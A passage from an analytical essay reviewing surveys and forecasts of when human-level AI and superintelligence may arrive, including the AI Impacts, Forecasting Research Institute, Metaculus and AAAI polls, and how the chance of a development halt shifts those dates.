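In an older survey by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, researchers named talent more often than computing power as the limit on their choice of projects. That finding and the low figure for researcher effort in the table could both be right, though they seem to conflict. A laboratory may badly need one more good engineer, while the field as a whole could lose half its researchers and still make most of its discoveries, because several groups often work on the same problem.

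### Dates for human-level AI

AI Impacts published its newest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, eight months before GPT-5 came out. About 10% of those invited replied, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. People at frontier developers are probably under-represented, because their companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its sample.

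Since the first survey, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* described in 2017, AI Impacts has asked about "high-level machine intelligence". This means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone has adopted them. It asks other respondents when machines will be able to take over every occupation. These are the years by which the combined forecasts give a 50% chance:

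| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

In the latest survey, the forecast dates for machines being able to do every task and every job were 56 years apart, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The reason for the gap is unknown. Smaller changes in wording matter too. In 2023, people asked for the year matching a given probability put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while people asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. The exact dates therefore deserve little confidence, though the fact that they have all moved earlier is informative.

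In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts also expected superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI. Davidson, by contrast, guessed that the step would take less than a year. If the surveyed researchers are right, people might have decades to see what human-level AI does before having to decide whether to go further. But AI Impacts also counted machines that were only vastly cheaper than people, which is a lower standard than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

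### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports more recent forecasts, from a survey in April and May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, and "superforecasters", who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions.

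The institute set a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

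Panellists therefore had to predict one another's opinions as well as the technology. Questions of this kind can confuse readers, and the Forecasting Research Institute has revised its account of an earlier round after critics pointed out that it had misreported one.

The panel also rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Superintelligence would presumably belong at level 10. On average, experts gave that level an 11% chance and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. They considered level 8 the most likely.

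Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, expect much earlier dates. In July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900. Both questions depend on fixed tests. To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass a conversation test, do well on reading and mathematics questions, and learn a difficult old video game. The question about the first general AI system has harder tests, including one in which a robot assembles a model car. A system could pass all of these and still be worse than a good lawyer or accountant at much of their work, so the earlier dates do not necessarily contradict the forecasts of the institute's panel.

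### Whether current methods are enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to TechSpot. About two-thirds of the respondents worked at universities and just over half were in North America, according to The Decoder.

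This is evidence against the simplest version of the second link, in which larger data centres are enough to reach superintelligence. But investors also pay for new ideas, so a researcher could expect scaling to fail and still expect well-funded laboratories to find what was missing. The question also concerned the approaches of 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since made much more use of training by trial and error.

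Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a smaller poll of 103 researchers, which the trade publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. About 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough, and 26% thought they might be. Some 22% said AGI already existed, under a definition that required only matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 6% said superintelligence already existed, and another 21% expected it in six to ten years.

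The fall from 76% to 52% is weak evidence that researchers have become more confident in current methods since the AAAI survey. The two polls had different respondents and different questions, and even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

### Separating technical difficulty from the chance of a halt

A forecast of when AGI will arrive usually combines a judgement about how hard it is to build with a judgement about how likely people are to stop trying. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, if nobody halts development, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 75% chance by 2045. She also thinks there is a one-in-three chance of a halt that starts soon and lasts beyond 2045. Her overall chance of AGI is then 33% by 2035 and 50% by 2045. The possibility of a halt has moved her median date from 2035 to 2045, although her view of the technology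 is the same.

Two forecasters can also give the same number for different reasons. One might think that AI development is locked in because nobody will stop, but give AGI only a 45% chance by 2040 because it is difficult. Another might reach 45% without thinking that development is locked in, by putting the chance of AGI at 90% if development continues and the chance of a lasting halt at 50%.

A conditional forecast avoids this problem by stating what to assume. AI Impacts told people who forecast high-level machine intelligence to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". This rules out a devastating war, but respondents had to guess whether it also ruled out a treaty. AI Impacts did not give this instruction to people who forecast the automation of every occupation. An expected halt could therefore explain some of the 56-year gap between the two sets of forecasts,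 but probably little, since the gap was already more than 60 years in 2016, when few people were discussing a halt.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 is conditional in another way, because it excludes futures in which the panel does not recognise AGI this century. The experts put the chance of recognition by then at 80%. Multiplying their conditional figures by 80% gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall median would be around 2057, although combining medians from different people is only approximate. The remaining 20% includes futures in which AGI is too difficult and futures in which governments prevent it. Because the definition requires a product on sale, it could also include a future in which a developer builds AGI but never releases it. The Metaculus questions are not conditional on whether AI development is halted, so forecasters have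 to allow for that possibility themselves.

Asking directly about a pause would help, but the answer would depend heavily on how the question defined one. OpenAI paused twice in 2026 if any deliberate stop to some training for a week or more counts. Nothing that year came close to a six-month pause by every leading developer. Answers about an AI winter would also depend on the definition. Meta's cut in 2022 would be enough if the question required only a fall below planned spending. If it required the four largest technology companies to halve their capital expenditure, the total would have to fall from about $725 billion to less than $363 billion.

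To test how much forecasters think investment matters, a survey could ask them for the chance of AGI by 2040 if capital expenditure halves before 2030, and again if it doesn't. Answers of 20% and 60% would suggest they think investment matters a great deal, while 50% and 60% would suggest they think it matters much less. Part of the difference, though, might arise because investors would cut spending if the technology disappointed them. The institute could put these questions to its panel, which it has already asked about company valuations and the construction of very large data centres, as reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

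Researchers' preferences are separate from their forecasts. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of surveyed researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll, which may be the same survey, almost 40% favoured slowing it.

Opinion was more evenly divided in December 2024. Portfolio reports that 34% of researchers thought faster progress would be best for humanity's future, 29% preferred the current pace, and 34% wanted slower progress. Yet 51% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. This gives some support to the third link, because it shows that people can take a warning seriously without agreeing to slow down, though most of these researchers do not run companies or governments.

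### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress in software. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts did not expect eight hours until 2030. If the length kept doubling every four months, AI would reach eight hours within about six months of the Mythos result. Such underestimates make a late response more likely, since a government that expects an ability in 2030 may have no rules ready if it arrives in 2026.

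This does not show that the dates for AGI are too late by a similar amount, because software is unusually easy to check. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected it to be 17 years before AI could install the wiring in a new house, and nothing similar has shown that forecast to be too late. They expected it to be 19 years before AI could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper, and the test by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that AI could not yet do this reliably in 2026.

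The long-range dates have changed too erratically to be reliable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, while the date for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier by 13. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and may have changed researchers' general impression of AI more than their views on particular tasks. From 2016 to 2024, the expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18, whereas an accurate forecast would have fallen by eight.

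Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 survey in which experts and superforecasters gave an 8% to 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Such forecasts about acceleration are still unresolved.
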